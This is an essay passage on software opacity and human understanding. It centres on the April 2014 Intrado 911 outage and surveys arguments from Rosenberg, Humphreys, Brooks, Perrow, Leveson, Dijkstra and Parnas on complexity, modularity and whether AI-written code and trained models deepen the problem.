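# Software complexity and human understanding: whether systems have become opaque to the people who run them, and whether AI makes this worse

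## What it means for software to be opaque, and to whom

Software is opaque to a person who cannot explain or predict what it does well enough for the task at hand. Since the 1970s, critics have warned that computer systems were becoming too complicated for anyone to understand, and many engineers have replied that a large system can run safely without any one person understanding all of it. AI has revived the argument because AI systems now write much of the code and trained models are now components of software. People on both sides say "nobody understands this system" without distinguishing the phrase's several meanings. A telephone failure in 2014 helps show how those meanings differ.

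### The 911 outage of April 2014

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, a call-routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped passing emergency calls to 81 call centres in seven US states. The routing centre belonged to Intrado, which routes 911 calls for telephone companies and public agencies. Washington State was the worst affected, with all 39 of its counties losing some or all of their 911 service for up to six hours. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, investigated the outage and described it in detail in *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014).

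The affected call centres still took calls over an older type of telephone line. For each of these calls, a module in Intrado's software reserved a line and wrote a numbered entry in a log. Intrado's programmers had set a maximum for the log numbers, which was 40 million calls according to the Washington State Attorney General's press release *Utilities and Transportation Commission to decide penalty following Jan. 12 hearing*. At 11:54 p.m. the count reached the maximum and the module stopped assigning lines. It sent no error that the rest of the system could act on, so requests went unanswered until timers ran out, and callers heard a busy signal. More than 6,600 calls failed, though as far as the FCC could tell nobody died as a result.

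For the first hour, Intrado's monitoring showed its staff nothing. Alarms began to arrive at 12:54 a.m. and eventually numbered several thousand, but the software ranked them as minor, a default setting that Intrado's system administrator had accepted. According to Washington's 911 coordination office, the system also bundled the alarms into a summary. The people on duty could therefore see the alarms but could not tell what was wrong. CenturyLink, the telephone company that held Washington's 911 contract and had hired Intrado to do the routing, also had an unrelated outage in Oregon that night, and for several hours both companies thought the two outages were a single problem.

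Intrado had a second routing centre in Miami that could have taken over the calls. The software did not switch to it automatically because the fault was ranked too low, and nobody switched by hand until about 6 a.m., when Intrado found the cause. King County's 911 office complained that Intrado first had to call in technicians and engineers from home. Service came back almost immediately once the calls went to Miami.

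Some outsiders saw the failure more clearly, although they could not see inside Intrado's systems. AT&T worked out from signalling messages that calls were failing after they reached Intrado. TCS, a contractor that routed 911 calls for Comcast's internet telephone customers, had a system that compared the number of calls Comcast asked it to route with the number of times call centres then looked up a caller's location. An alarm went off when the lookups fell far below the calls. TCS rang Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and the two companies rerouted Comcast's callers. Dispatchers in Washington noticed only that the phones were oddly quiet. According to the Washington State Attorney General, when they reported this, CenturyLink at first told them it knew of no problem. Call centres in northern California noticed nothing and learned of the outage from the FCC's investigators.

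Somers (2017) wrote in *The Coming Software Apocalypse*, an *Atlantic* article many readers will know, that Intrado's programmers had created no alarms, that nobody knew what was happening, and that the whole of Washington was without 911. The outage was not quite total, since 792 of the 6,410 calls attempted in Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina got through, most likely by way of Miami. The error about alarms matters more, because thousands of alarms arrived and meant nothing to the people reading them. That makes the outage a much better example of opacity than it would be if somebody had forgotten to install alarms.

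### Engineers, operators and the people affected

The counter was more obscure to some people than to others. Intrado's engineers had written its ceiling into the program, where an engineer who looked for it could find it. The operators, meaning the people who run a system and must respond when it misbehaves, had only the alarms. One caller, a mother in Everett, failed to get through 37 times while an intruder threatened her home. She needed to be told that 911 was down and which other number to dial, not what the log numbers meant. Some call centres announced the outage and the alternative numbers through social media and highway signs.

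*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), a paper on machine learning systems, divides people more finely, into seven roles. These include owners, people who act on a system's output, and examiners who audit the system, as the FCC's investigators did here. One person can hold two roles. A dispatcher operates a call centre and is also affected by whatever Intrado's software does.

Long before the outage, Rosenberg (1980) argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on the context in which people use it and the criteria by which they judge it. Incomprehensibility is not a property of the system itself, as colour is of an orange. An airline reservation system may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but obscure to the analysts who have to modify it, because changing a system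 requires a different understanding from relying on it.

Rosenberg, who argued more broadly that people end up trusting systems they cannot understand, also defined a system broadly. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, had said in a lecture that the source text completely defines a system. Rosenberg thought this left out the people who design, maintain and use it, and the problem it is supposed to solve. When Bank of America computerised its operations in the late 1960s, its designers found that no complete set of rules for banking existed, because staff had settled unusual cases one at a time. The designers had to write rules, which changed how the bank worked. A clerk could have read every line of such a program and still not known why it treated a customer differently from how the branch had. The 911 case also supports Rosenberg's view, because someone reading Intrado's code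 could have found the ceiling but not learned that the night staff would mistake several thousand alarms for a minor fault.

A weakness of the definition is that it counts the clerk's confidence as understanding, when that confidence may show only that nothing has gone wrong yet. On 8 April 2014, the day before the state's 911 outage began, Washington's dispatchers probably found their telephone system clear enough. For people who have to respond to failures, the criteria should cover failures as well as normal operation.

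### Size, complexity and control

People who complain that software is opaque often also say that it is too big, too complex, and that people have lost control of it. These are separate complaints, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Size is the easiest property to separate from opacity. MACSYMA, a program for solving calculus problems, was extremely large for its day, but Rosenberg still considered it understandable. Its users knew the mathematics it was built on, so they could recognise a wrong answer without reading any code. In Intrado's failure, by contrast, the faulty part was a single number, yet the failure baffled a room of professionals for five hours.

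A system's complexity depends on how many different parts it has and how they interact. Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that programs are more complex for their size than perhaps anything else people build, because programmers merge any two parts that are alike into one. A program therefore grows by adding different parts, whereas a building can grow by repeating floors. Because these parts interact, a program's complexity grows faster than its length. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Software also has no natural shape in space, so engineers need several overlapping diagrams instead of a single floor plan, such as one for the flow of data and another for the order of events.

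Brooks divided the difficulty of building software into two kinds. Essential complexity comes from the task itself. Tax software, for example, must deal with the tax code whatever language it is written in. Accidental complexity comes from the means of carrying out the task. Early programmers had to think about registers and bits, and high-level languages freed them from most of that. Brooks predicted that no single invention would bring a tenfold gain within a decade because he doubted that accidental difficulties took up anywhere near nine-tenths of the work. Removing a share *a* of the work speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which reaches ten only when *a* is nine-tenths.

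The distinction matters for any tool that promises to make software simpler, since a tool can remove accidental complexity and leave the essential kind untouched. It is harder to apply than it looks, though. Emergency calls don't require a ceiling of 40 million, so the ceiling was plainly accidental in Brooks's sense. But the module that did the counting existed because a new internet-based network had to work with old telephone lines, and Brooks classed the need to conform to other people's systems as essential.

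It is debatable how much complexity was to blame for the outage. The FCC's investigators pointed out that Washington's older network had used about ten routers within the state, whereas the new one sent each call to Colorado or Florida and back, through more equipment and more stages where it could fail. This suggests that the system had become too complex for the people running it. But when the FCC (2015) announced fines of $16 million for CenturyLink and $1.4 million for Intrado, it concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage, which makes carelessness seem the more likely cause.

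An operator can have control over a system without understanding it, or the reverse. TCS and Comcast rescued their callers without knowing what had gone wrong inside Intrado. After the outage, Intrado added an alarm that operators can also act on without knowing the cause, because it goes off whenever the share of calls completed over a fifteen-minute period drops too low, whatever the reason. CenturyLink, by its own account, told Intrado of the trouble at 12:58 a.m., but could not fix it directly because the equipment was Intrado's.

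### Not knowing the steps

Philosophers of science have a stricter notion of opacity. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Roughly, these are the steps that bear on whether the result is justified, and they can vary with the person. A mathematician, for example, may skip a line of a proof that a student has to see. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if a being of their kind could never know all of those elements. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the idea to AI and treats "never" as a practical limit set by time, money and computing power.

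Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which perform so many calculations so quickly that no person or group could follow them. He thought this opacity had a different origin from the kind found in ordinary scientific projects, where no one person understands everything because the members have divided the work. In those projects somebody can usually explain each part, but nobody has followed all the steps of a large simulation.

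By this standard, Intrado's software was opaque to the night staff at one in the morning, but the cause of the failure was no longer opaque by six. The software was never essentially opaque, since engineers found the fault and could explain it in a sentence. The word "all" makes the definition too strict. Nobody checks every addition in a payroll run, yet it would be odd to call payroll software opaque for that reason. A looser test, whether people know enough to do their jobs, is more useful for those who build and run systems. Humphreys's stronger notion of essential opacity still helps distinguish what a good engineer could work out in a few hours from what no amount of reading would reveal.

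### Two ways AI enters

AI can write software or be a component of it. When it writes software, it uses ordinary programming languages. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports this figure and adds that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured. Engineers can read such code, so Rosenberg's question of whom it is clear to, and for what purpose, applies unchanged. But there may never have been a person who knew why the code is the way it is, whereas a programmer set Intrado's ceiling.

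When AI is a component of a system, it raises a different difficulty because nobody wrote its behaviour. Engineers choose the general form of a neural network and write the training procedure, which adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs fit the training data. Humphreys later called the result representational opacity. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the term covers both how a network builds up its model of the world and what that model contains. A trained network has no line of code that an engineer could search for, as they could search an ordinary program for a limit on a counter.

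Four views on whether software has become opaque, and whether AI makes this worse, have serious defenders. The first is that software has already outgrown human understanding. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by Somers, says people are building systems "beyond our ability to intellectually manage". The second is that engineers can govern a large system without anyone understanding all of it, much as they always have. Even *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper that raises concerns about AI, acknowledges that no one developer understands a whole system. The third, a newer view, is that AI worsens the loss of understanding by producing working code that people accept without learning how it works. Some researchers call this shortfall cognitive debt. The fourth is that AI can make software easier to understand by explaining it, or make reading the code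 unnecessary by testing and proving what it does. Some people hold more than one of these views. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), for example, describe AI as both a cause of cognitive debt and a way to reduce it.

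## The view that software has outgrown human understanding

The engineers, philosophers and social critics who hold this view have different reasons. Some point to how many things a program can do, some to what happens to it over the years, and some to what happens to the people who rely on it.

### Counting the paths

A branch is a point where a program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. If one line in ten of a 1,000-line program is a branch, the program has 100 of them. If their conditions can come out in any combination, each branch doubles the number of paths through the program, which gives 2^100 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that tested a billion paths a second would need some 40 trillion years to test them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A 1,000-line program is tiny compared with Microsoft's programming tool Visual Studio, which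 had more than 55 million lines when Somers wrote about it in 2017.

In *Software Intensive Science*, Symons and Horner (2014) built a philosophical argument on this sum. Scientists can usually learn how an instrument errs from a sample of perhaps a hundred readings. Symons and Horner argue that sampling doesn't give the same assurance about software, because standard statistics treats errors as random variables, and errors in a program with many branches need not behave that way. They conclude that the only general way to learn how a program's errors are distributed is to test every path, which would take too long for programs of more than about 300 lines. Any science that depends on longer programs would therefore contain errors whose distribution nobody can know. Their threshold is slightly off. Thirty branches give about a billion paths, not the hundred million they state, so testing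 them all at their assumed rate of one per second would take 34 years instead of five to ten. The correction hardly affects their argument, because the number of paths doubles with each added branch.

Two philosophers of computing replied. Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepted the main argument but denied that it sets software apart, since scientists face similar limits when they evaluate natural systems. Angius also named two methods that avoid running every path. Static analysers examine a program's text without running it, and model checkers search the states of a mathematical model of the program. Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, agreed that both methods work within limits and that engineers use them too little. But a static analyser cannot account for values that appear only when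 the program runs, and a model checker verifies only the model, which may differ from the program.

The other reply, Primiero's *On the ontology of the computing process and the epistemology of the computed* (2014), was more sympathetic, though it noted that conditional statements matter less in some programming languages than in others.

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, calculated that fully automatic testing of their 1,000-line program would take about 10,000 lifetimes of the universe, even if the only delay were the time light takes to cross a metre. They also offered a proof that no method can verify, in finite time, every program that has to do arithmetic. The proof doesn't rule out verifying one particular program, which is usually what an engineer wants to do. They also report that model checkers have verified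 hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states, far more than the number of paths in their example, so a huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a system impossible to check.

A program with a huge number of possible paths can still be understood. Suppose a program has 100 branches, each of which turns one light on a panel on or off. The panel can show about 10^30 patterns, but anyone who has read the program can predict all of them, and two runs, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, exercise every branch. In 1976 the mathematician Thomas McCabe devised a measure that counts only independent paths, of which this program has 101. The total number of paths becomes alarming when the effect of one branch depends on what other branches have done, because a tester then cannot test each one separately. Designers can also limit the number of paths. Symons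 and Horner mention that ordinary pacemaker software is designed to have very few, because an untested path could kill the patient.

### When every part works

Interaction between parts is therefore a better reason for worry than the number of paths. Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* gives an example from aviation. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, so pilots need a warning early enough to lower the nose. US regulators issued a directive about one aircraft because its warning could come late if the stall conditions arose while the flaps were moving. Every component met its specification, so engineers could have tested the flaps and the warning separately for years without finding the problem.

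Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, had described accidents of this general kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the design of certain systems, however rarely they happen. These systems combine interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan or foresee, with tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A few small faults can then combine into a failure that the operators have never seen and have no time to work out.

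Perrow doubted that better management could fix this. Tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses, but people on the spot must be free to improvise when parts interact in unexpected ways. He thought an organisation could not fully provide both, and concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

Leveson applied Perrow's two properties to software. In a mechanical system, every connection between parts takes up space and costs money, which limits how many there can be. Software removes that limit. A complicated design is as easy to build as a simple one, or easier, and designers get no warning when they have gone too far. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility". Engineers often install a computer to coordinate parts that used to work separately, which adds interactions and tightens the coupling. A system fails Leveson's standard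 for a safe design, intellectual manageability, once its designers can no longer anticipate the interactions or guard against them. Leveson told Somers that the electromechanical interlockings at railway crossings used to meet this standard, because a few sheets of paper could describe the whole system and engineers could test every configuration by running trains.

Installing spares, the traditional remedy for unreliable parts, can make matters worse when the parts are software. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one contained an error. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

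Leveson also reports that almost all software-related accidents of the previous two decades came from flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its designers had specified but the specification was wrong. One military aircraft's software kept the load balanced by choosing which bombs and empty fuel tanks to drop. It kept dropping them when the plane was upside down, and they dented the wing. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably shut off its engines too early because its software treated a signal caused by the jolt of its legs unfolding as touchdown.

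These cases support a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from them. A competent reader could probably have followed every line of the bomb-dropping program. Its designers had not considered that the plane might fly upside down, which is a gap in their understanding of the aircraft and its use, not of the code. Accident reports are also a one-sided sample, because they include the interactions that designers missed but not the ones they caught.

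### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that for many large programs, nobody still knew why each part was there. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he described programs that teams had patched together over years, until the original programmers had left and no one understood the result. He argued that institutions were making decisions with programs whose rules nobody could state any longer, and that those rules had become very hard to change. Someone who alters a program without understanding it may break it and be unable to repair it, so an organisation in this position keeps a policy because it is afraid to touch the software.

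Rosenberg took the point further in a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. He argued that so many people work on a large system over so long a time that eventually no group of them can count as its authors or understand it well enough to guarantee its reliability. Unlike MACSYMA, the systems that turn out to be incomprehensible often have no well-formed theory behind them.

Some accounts of Weizenbaum mix this problem with a different one. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, illustrates his incomprehensible programs with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the slides, people can know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. But Deep Blue had known authors, who could explain its method. Its moves were hard to explain because it examined so many positions, which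 is closer to Humphreys's difficulty with simulations than to a program whose authors are gone.

Meir Lehman, who studied successive releases of IBM's OS/360 operating system with Laszlo Belady in the 1970s, formulated a law that a program's complexity grows as people keep changing it, unless they work to hold that complexity steady or reduce it. The law applies to programs that people use in the world, which have to change because the world does. A programmer who needs to add a feature quickly puts it wherever it fits, and the program's structure gets a little worse. Repairing the structure takes time and gives users nothing they can see, so managers tend to postpone it.

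Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, a program becomes more complex as it is changed unless people work to maintain or reduce that complexity. The law therefore predicts incomprehensible programs only where nobody does this work. Lehman compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, and people often quote it as if decay were just as inevitable. Researchers have since tested the law on many programs, with mixed results.

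### Trust without checking

Rosenberg argued that people readily rely on systems they cannot check. Someone who receives the output of a large system can either redo the work by hand or accept the result, and accepting it is nearly always cheaper. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had observed that a well-paid employee cannot justify spending a week on something a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg also wrote that people who suggested checking the computer looked behind the times and could hurt their chances of promotion. Users who found a fault often changed their own habits to suit the system, because repairing it cost too much and they could no longer manage without it.

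These steps lead people from relying on a system to trusting it without good reason, and eventually nobody is accountable for what it does. Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that responsibility has "altogether evaporated" where people defer to a machine, and Rosenberg asked who could be responsible for a system that had merely evolved. Primiero wrote in 2014 that the more people trust a computation, the less transparent its use becomes.

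Trusting something one doesn't understand is often sensible. Airline passengers do it, and a long safety record justifies their trust. Rosenberg's argument is most convincing where there is no such record and no independent way to notice a mistake. A payroll clerk will hear from the staff within days if the program underpays them. But a bank that uses a program to decide on loans may never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

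### Entanglement, overcomplication and apocalypse

In 2016 and 2017 three writers brought these arguments to a wider public. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine supercomputer in the 1980s, published the essay *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement* in 2016. He wrote that during the Enlightenment people came to believe they could understand the world by taking it apart and could then control it. He argued that their technology has since become so complicated, and so bound up with nature and their own lives, that they can no longer fully understand or control the world. He called the new period the Age of Entanglement.

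Hillis had met the problem on a small scale in his own work. In *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), he described using a process like natural selection to produce sorting programs. A computer generated programs made of random instructions, kept those that sorted numbers best, combined and varied them, and repeated this over many generations. The surviving programs sorted well, but when Hillis studied their instructions carefully, he could find no explanation of how they worked that was simpler than the instructions themselves.

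Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, took up Hillis's idea in *Overcomplicated* (2016). He blamed the accumulation of old code, the growing number of connections between systems, and the rare cases that programs must handle, such as leap years in a calendar. He thought technology had come to resemble a living thing with a long and untidy history, so he advised people to study it as biologists study organisms. Field biologists collect specimens, expect exceptions, and learn about an organism by disturbing it and watching what happens, whereas physicists look for a few principles that explain everything. His advice implies that engineers should treat bugs as specimens that reveal how a system actually behaves.

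This advice is useful to anyone who inherits a system without access to its authors. But the comparison with biology is limited, because engineers can read a program's source code and rewrite the parts that confuse them, while biologists can do little of that with a frog. An engineer who only observes may be tolerating a mess that somebody ought to clean up.

Somers concentrated on the programmers. Chris Granger, who had watched people use Visual Studio from behind a one-way mirror, told him that they spent most of their effort "playing computer" in their heads, picturing what the machine would do. The article's most detailed case is Toyota. After many drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, a NASA team studied Toyota's code for nearly ten months. It found no evidence that software was to blame but could not rule it out. Michael Barr, an expert witness for the victims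 of a 2007 crash in Oklahoma, then led a team that spent 18 months on the code. They called it "spaghetti" and demonstrated more than ten million ways the car's computer could cause unintended acceleration. The jury found Toyota responsible.

Barr was working for one side in a lawsuit, and showing that software could cause a car to accelerate does not show that it did so in that crash. The case is still strong evidence of opacity, because two expert teams with access to the code spent a combined total of more than two years on it and could not settle what had happened in the crash.

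### "Nobody does" and "nobody could"

The claim that nobody understands these systems can mean that nobody currently does, or that nobody could even with unlimited time and money. Most of the evidence supports only the first, weaker claim. Somers's article fits the weaker claim despite its title, because much of it describes methods that already make complex software reliable but that most of the industry chooses not to use.

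Leveson writes in a history of the steam engine that high-pressure engines spread in the first half of the nineteenth century and that their boilers often exploded. Engineers knew a good deal about steam in the cylinder but little about how pressure built up in the boiler or what corrosion did to it, and the safety devices they added did not work. They came to understand boilers well after the middle of the century, and accidents fell rapidly. Software may likewise be ahead of its science for a few decades. The comparison is discouraging in one respect, because a large program may change many times before an engineer has finished studying it, whereas the physics of boilers stayed the same.

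The stronger claim has less support. The path count shows that nobody could follow every possible run of a program, which makes programs essentially opaque in Humphreys's strict sense, but the panel of lights shows that people can understand a program without following every run. Perrow's pessimism is about what organisations can manage, and an exceptional organisation might prove him wrong. Hillis's sorting programs come closest to supporting the claim, because he could read every instruction and still found no explanation of how they worked. However, nobody wrote those programs, so they are weak evidence about software that people design.

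A common objection to this view is that nobody ever understood a large system alone. No single engineer in 1950 could have explained the entire American telephone network, yet it worked. The objection succeeds against nostalgia for a time when people understood their machines. Leveson's railway interlocking was a small machine, so comparing it with a modern car exaggerates how much understanding has been lost. Hillis's account of the Enlightenment has the same problem, because the people who ran steam engines in the 1830s certainly didn't understand them.

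This objection is weaker against the argument from interactions. A group can share the work of understanding a system only if the explanations of its parts together explain the whole. The engineers who built the flaps and those who built the stall warning could each have explained their own work correctly, and neither explanation would have included the delay. Where the original programmers have left, as in the systems Weizenbaum described, no one is left to explain some of the parts either. The view is therefore most defensible as the claim that, for some systems, everyone involved could pool what they know and still fail to predict a dangerous behaviour. The stall warning was such a system until someone found the delay and explained it well enough for regulators to act, which happened after the aircraft was already flying.

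## The view that large systems can be governed without anyone understanding the whole

Engineers who defend large systems mostly accept that nobody can follow every path through a program or hold all of it in mind, but they deny that anyone has to. They argue that in a well-arranged system, a person can work safely on one part if they understand that part and know what the neighbouring parts are guaranteed to do.

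### Reasoning from structure

In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made an early and influential case for writing only "intellectually manageable" programs, whose correctness a person can argue from their structure. He objected to the usual practice of writing a program first and testing it afterwards, arguing that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. He proposed that programmers instead develop the program and the argument for its correctness together. One of his rules was that nobody should write a loop, a set of instructions that the computer repeats, without proving that it will stop and stating something that stays true on every repetition.

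A program that finds the largest of 100 numbers shows how this works. It holds the first number, compares it with each of the other 99, and keeps the larger each time. Each comparison can go either way, so the program has 2^99 paths, or about 6 × 10^29. But at every stage the number it holds is the largest so far. That is true at the start, each comparison keeps it true, and the loop must stop because the list runs out. This argument covers every path, and it would work equally well for a million numbers.

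Dijkstra also rejected a supposed law that the effort of understanding a program grows with the square of its length. Once a programmer has proved that a routine finds the largest number, other people can rely on that fact and ignore the loop inside it. Dijkstra thought that with enough abstraction of this kind, the effort would have to grow only in proportion to the program's length. He called this an assumption that experience had not yet disproved.

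He predicted, much too optimistically, that well before the end of the 1970s programmers would build the most demanding systems of the time with a few percent of the labour then needed, and that these systems would be virtually free of bugs. Decades later Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist who worked on spacecraft software at NASA, gave a rule of thumb of roughly one defect per thousand lines remaining after all reviews and tests. Exceptional effort sometimes lowers this to one per ten thousand, but engineers know no reliable way to reach zero in large applications. Even at the lower rate, a program of 7.5 million lines would have about 750 defects.

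The failed forecast is weak evidence against the method, because few programmers adopted it. Proofs are slow to write by hand, though that may matter less now that AI can write some of them. A more serious limitation is that a proof doesn't check whether the program was given the right task. Even if a programmer had proved that the bomb-dropping software kept the aircraft's load balanced, the bombs would still have dented the wing.

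### Modules, pairs and rooms

The square law that Dijkstra disputed comes from counting pairs of parts. If any part of a system may affect any other, *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 parts form 4,950. Suppose engineers group the parts into ten modules of ten and allow each pair of modules to affect each other only through a single interface. The ten modules contain 45 pairs of parts each and form 45 pairs among themselves, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. An engineer in charge of one module has to think about only 54 of these, the 45 pairs inside it and its nine interfaces with other modules.

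The saving disappears if the interfaces are too wide. If every part of one module can still affect every part of another, each interface includes 100 pairs of parts, and the total goes back to 4,950.

David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) explained how to keep interfaces narrow. Parnas pointed out that many notoriously troubled systems already consisted of modules, so dividing a program was not enough. His example was a small indexing program that repeatedly moves the first word of a line to the end and lists all the versions alphabetically. From "emergency calls fail" it also makes "calls fail emergency" and "fail emergency calls".

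Most programmers would give each step its own module, so that one reads the lines, another rotates them, another sorts them and another prints them. All four modules work on the same tables in memory, so the programmers who write them must all know, for example, that the tables pack four characters into each unit of memory. Anyone who changes the packing has to change every module. Anyone who wants to understand the printing module must also learn something about the other three.

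Parnas preferred to build each module around a design decision that the rest of the program does not depend on, a principle he called information hiding. In his version, one module stores the lines, and the others can only get a particular character of a particular word from it. A programmer can then change how the characters are packed by editing only that module. Parnas noted that the two versions might be identical once compiled to machine code. They would then differ only in how people had divided them for writing and reading, which fits Rosenberg's view that incomprehensibility is not a property of the system itself.

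The evidence was modest. Parnas called the gain in comprehensibility his "subjective judgment", and his example was a program that a good programmer could have written in a week or two. He also found an error in his own design. He had specified that the module that rotated the lines would supply them in a fixed order, which the other modules did not need and which ruled out some ways of building the program. If Parnas could reveal too much about a module in a program this small, other engineers will probably do so in large ones.

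In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly but the subsystems affect one another only weakly. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures are uneven at first, the cubicles within each room will be almost equally warm after several hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Someone studying one room can ignore the others for the first few hours. After that, one thermometer in each room is enough to follow the whole building.

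Simon's idea is about how a system behaves, while Parnas's is about how people divide its text. A program's text can be divided into separate modules that still interact strongly when it runs. Simon conceded that few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought many natural ones are, because complex things evolve much faster when they can form from stable smaller units. Software is under less pressure to take this form, since a programmer can connect two distant parts with a single line of code. Simon remarked that telephone wires allow strong and specific interactions over great distances.

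Weak connections can also suddenly become strong. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's work, identifies non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. In a non-linear system, a small change in one part can have a disproportionate effect on another. Intrado's log counter had no effect on whether 911 calls got through until it reached its limit, and then it blocked them. An engineer who measured the connection before then would have found no sign of a problem.

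### Knowledge in teams and records

When engineers divide a program into modules, they can also divide the work of understanding it. To study how this happens in practice, Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed people from 17 large software projects for a paper published in 1988. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* cites their work as a classic observation that the understanding of a system is spread across its developers. By that paper's standard, a team needs enough shared understanding to change the system safely, coordinate its work and remain accountable. One warning sign is that people lose track of who knows what.

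But the field study also found that few people knew the software's application well and that communication often broke down. Distributed knowledge is useful in an emergency only if it reaches the right person in time. Intrado had this problem on the night of the 911 outage, when it had to call in engineers from home.

People outside the team can learn some of this from records. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody had reasons for judging it fit for a purpose. Outsiders can examine those reasons in the system's requirements, design documents and tests, and compare its inputs with its results. Aircraft designers, for example, may start from the rule that moving a control must always move the corresponding surface of the plane. It follows that the surface needs several actuators, the devices that move it, so that the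 others still work if one fails. An inspector can check that reasoning without tracing every circuit.

Kroll blames opacity on the choices of those who design and control a system. An advertising company may be unable to say why someone saw a particular advertisement, but it could have designed its system to record the reason. It didn't, because it could make money by measuring clicks. Kroll considers it malpractice to deploy inadequate technology and then call its bad results unavoidable.

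The 911 outage fits this argument well, because people at Intrado chose both the ceiling and the ranking of the alarms. The late stall warning fits it less well, because complete and accurate records of every component could still have missed the dangerous delay. Kroll accepts that nobody can demand perfect foresight. The argument is more convincing about who should be held responsible for a system than about whether its designers could have predicted everything it would do.

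### Analysing dangerous commands

Leveson shares the critics' diagnosis but not Perrow's conclusion that society must give up some technologies. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she urges engineers to remove unnecessary complexity and use better methods to analyse what remains. She would also keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, because she sees no way to make it trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future.

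Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and maintains a model of the process's state. Accidents often happen because the model is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, registered a landing while the craft was still in the air.

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA on its missile defence system shortly before deploying it. Leveson explains the method with a fictional version of that system:

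1. Analysts name the hazard they want to prevent, which here is an accidental launch.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Operators send commands to a fire-control computer, which sends commands to a launch station, which controls the interceptor missile. Reports and measurements travel back the other way.
3. They take each command and ask when it would be dangerous. "Fire Enable" makes the launch station ready to accept launch orders, so it is dangerous when there is no threat.
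4. They work out how that could happen and change the design to prevent it.

In one scenario, the fire-control computer sends Fire Enable if an operator has given permission to fire and the computer has at least one "active" track, meaning an object it is following. The specification did not make clear when a track stopped being active. The developers explained that the operators decided this, for example by having tracks expire after a period without radar contact. But an operator could turn off all the expiry conditions. An old track would then stay active forever, and the computer would send Fire Enable after one mistaken permission to fire, even with no threat in the sky.

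In another scenario, the computer sends Fire Enable and then cancels it because the target turns out to be friendly. The two commands travel on separate channels, so they could arrive in the wrong order and leave the launch station enabled.

The old track can cause trouble even if nothing breaks. The analysts had to combine what the specification required with what the developers knew about the operators' procedures to discover the problem. STPA makes this manageable by starting from a few accidents that matter and working backwards, so analysts can ignore interactions that could not contribute to them. They can still miss a scenario or leave an important connection out of a diagram. Leveson says evaluations have shown her methods to be much more effective than older ones, but she is not a neutral judge because she invented them.

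### The Space Shuttle's software

Leveson's best evidence that software can be reliable is the program that flew the Space Shuttle, which she says shows that the unreliability of most software is "technically not necessary". According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), the program had about 420,000 lines, and engineers maintained another 1.4 million lines of software to build and test it. About 275 people supported the work.

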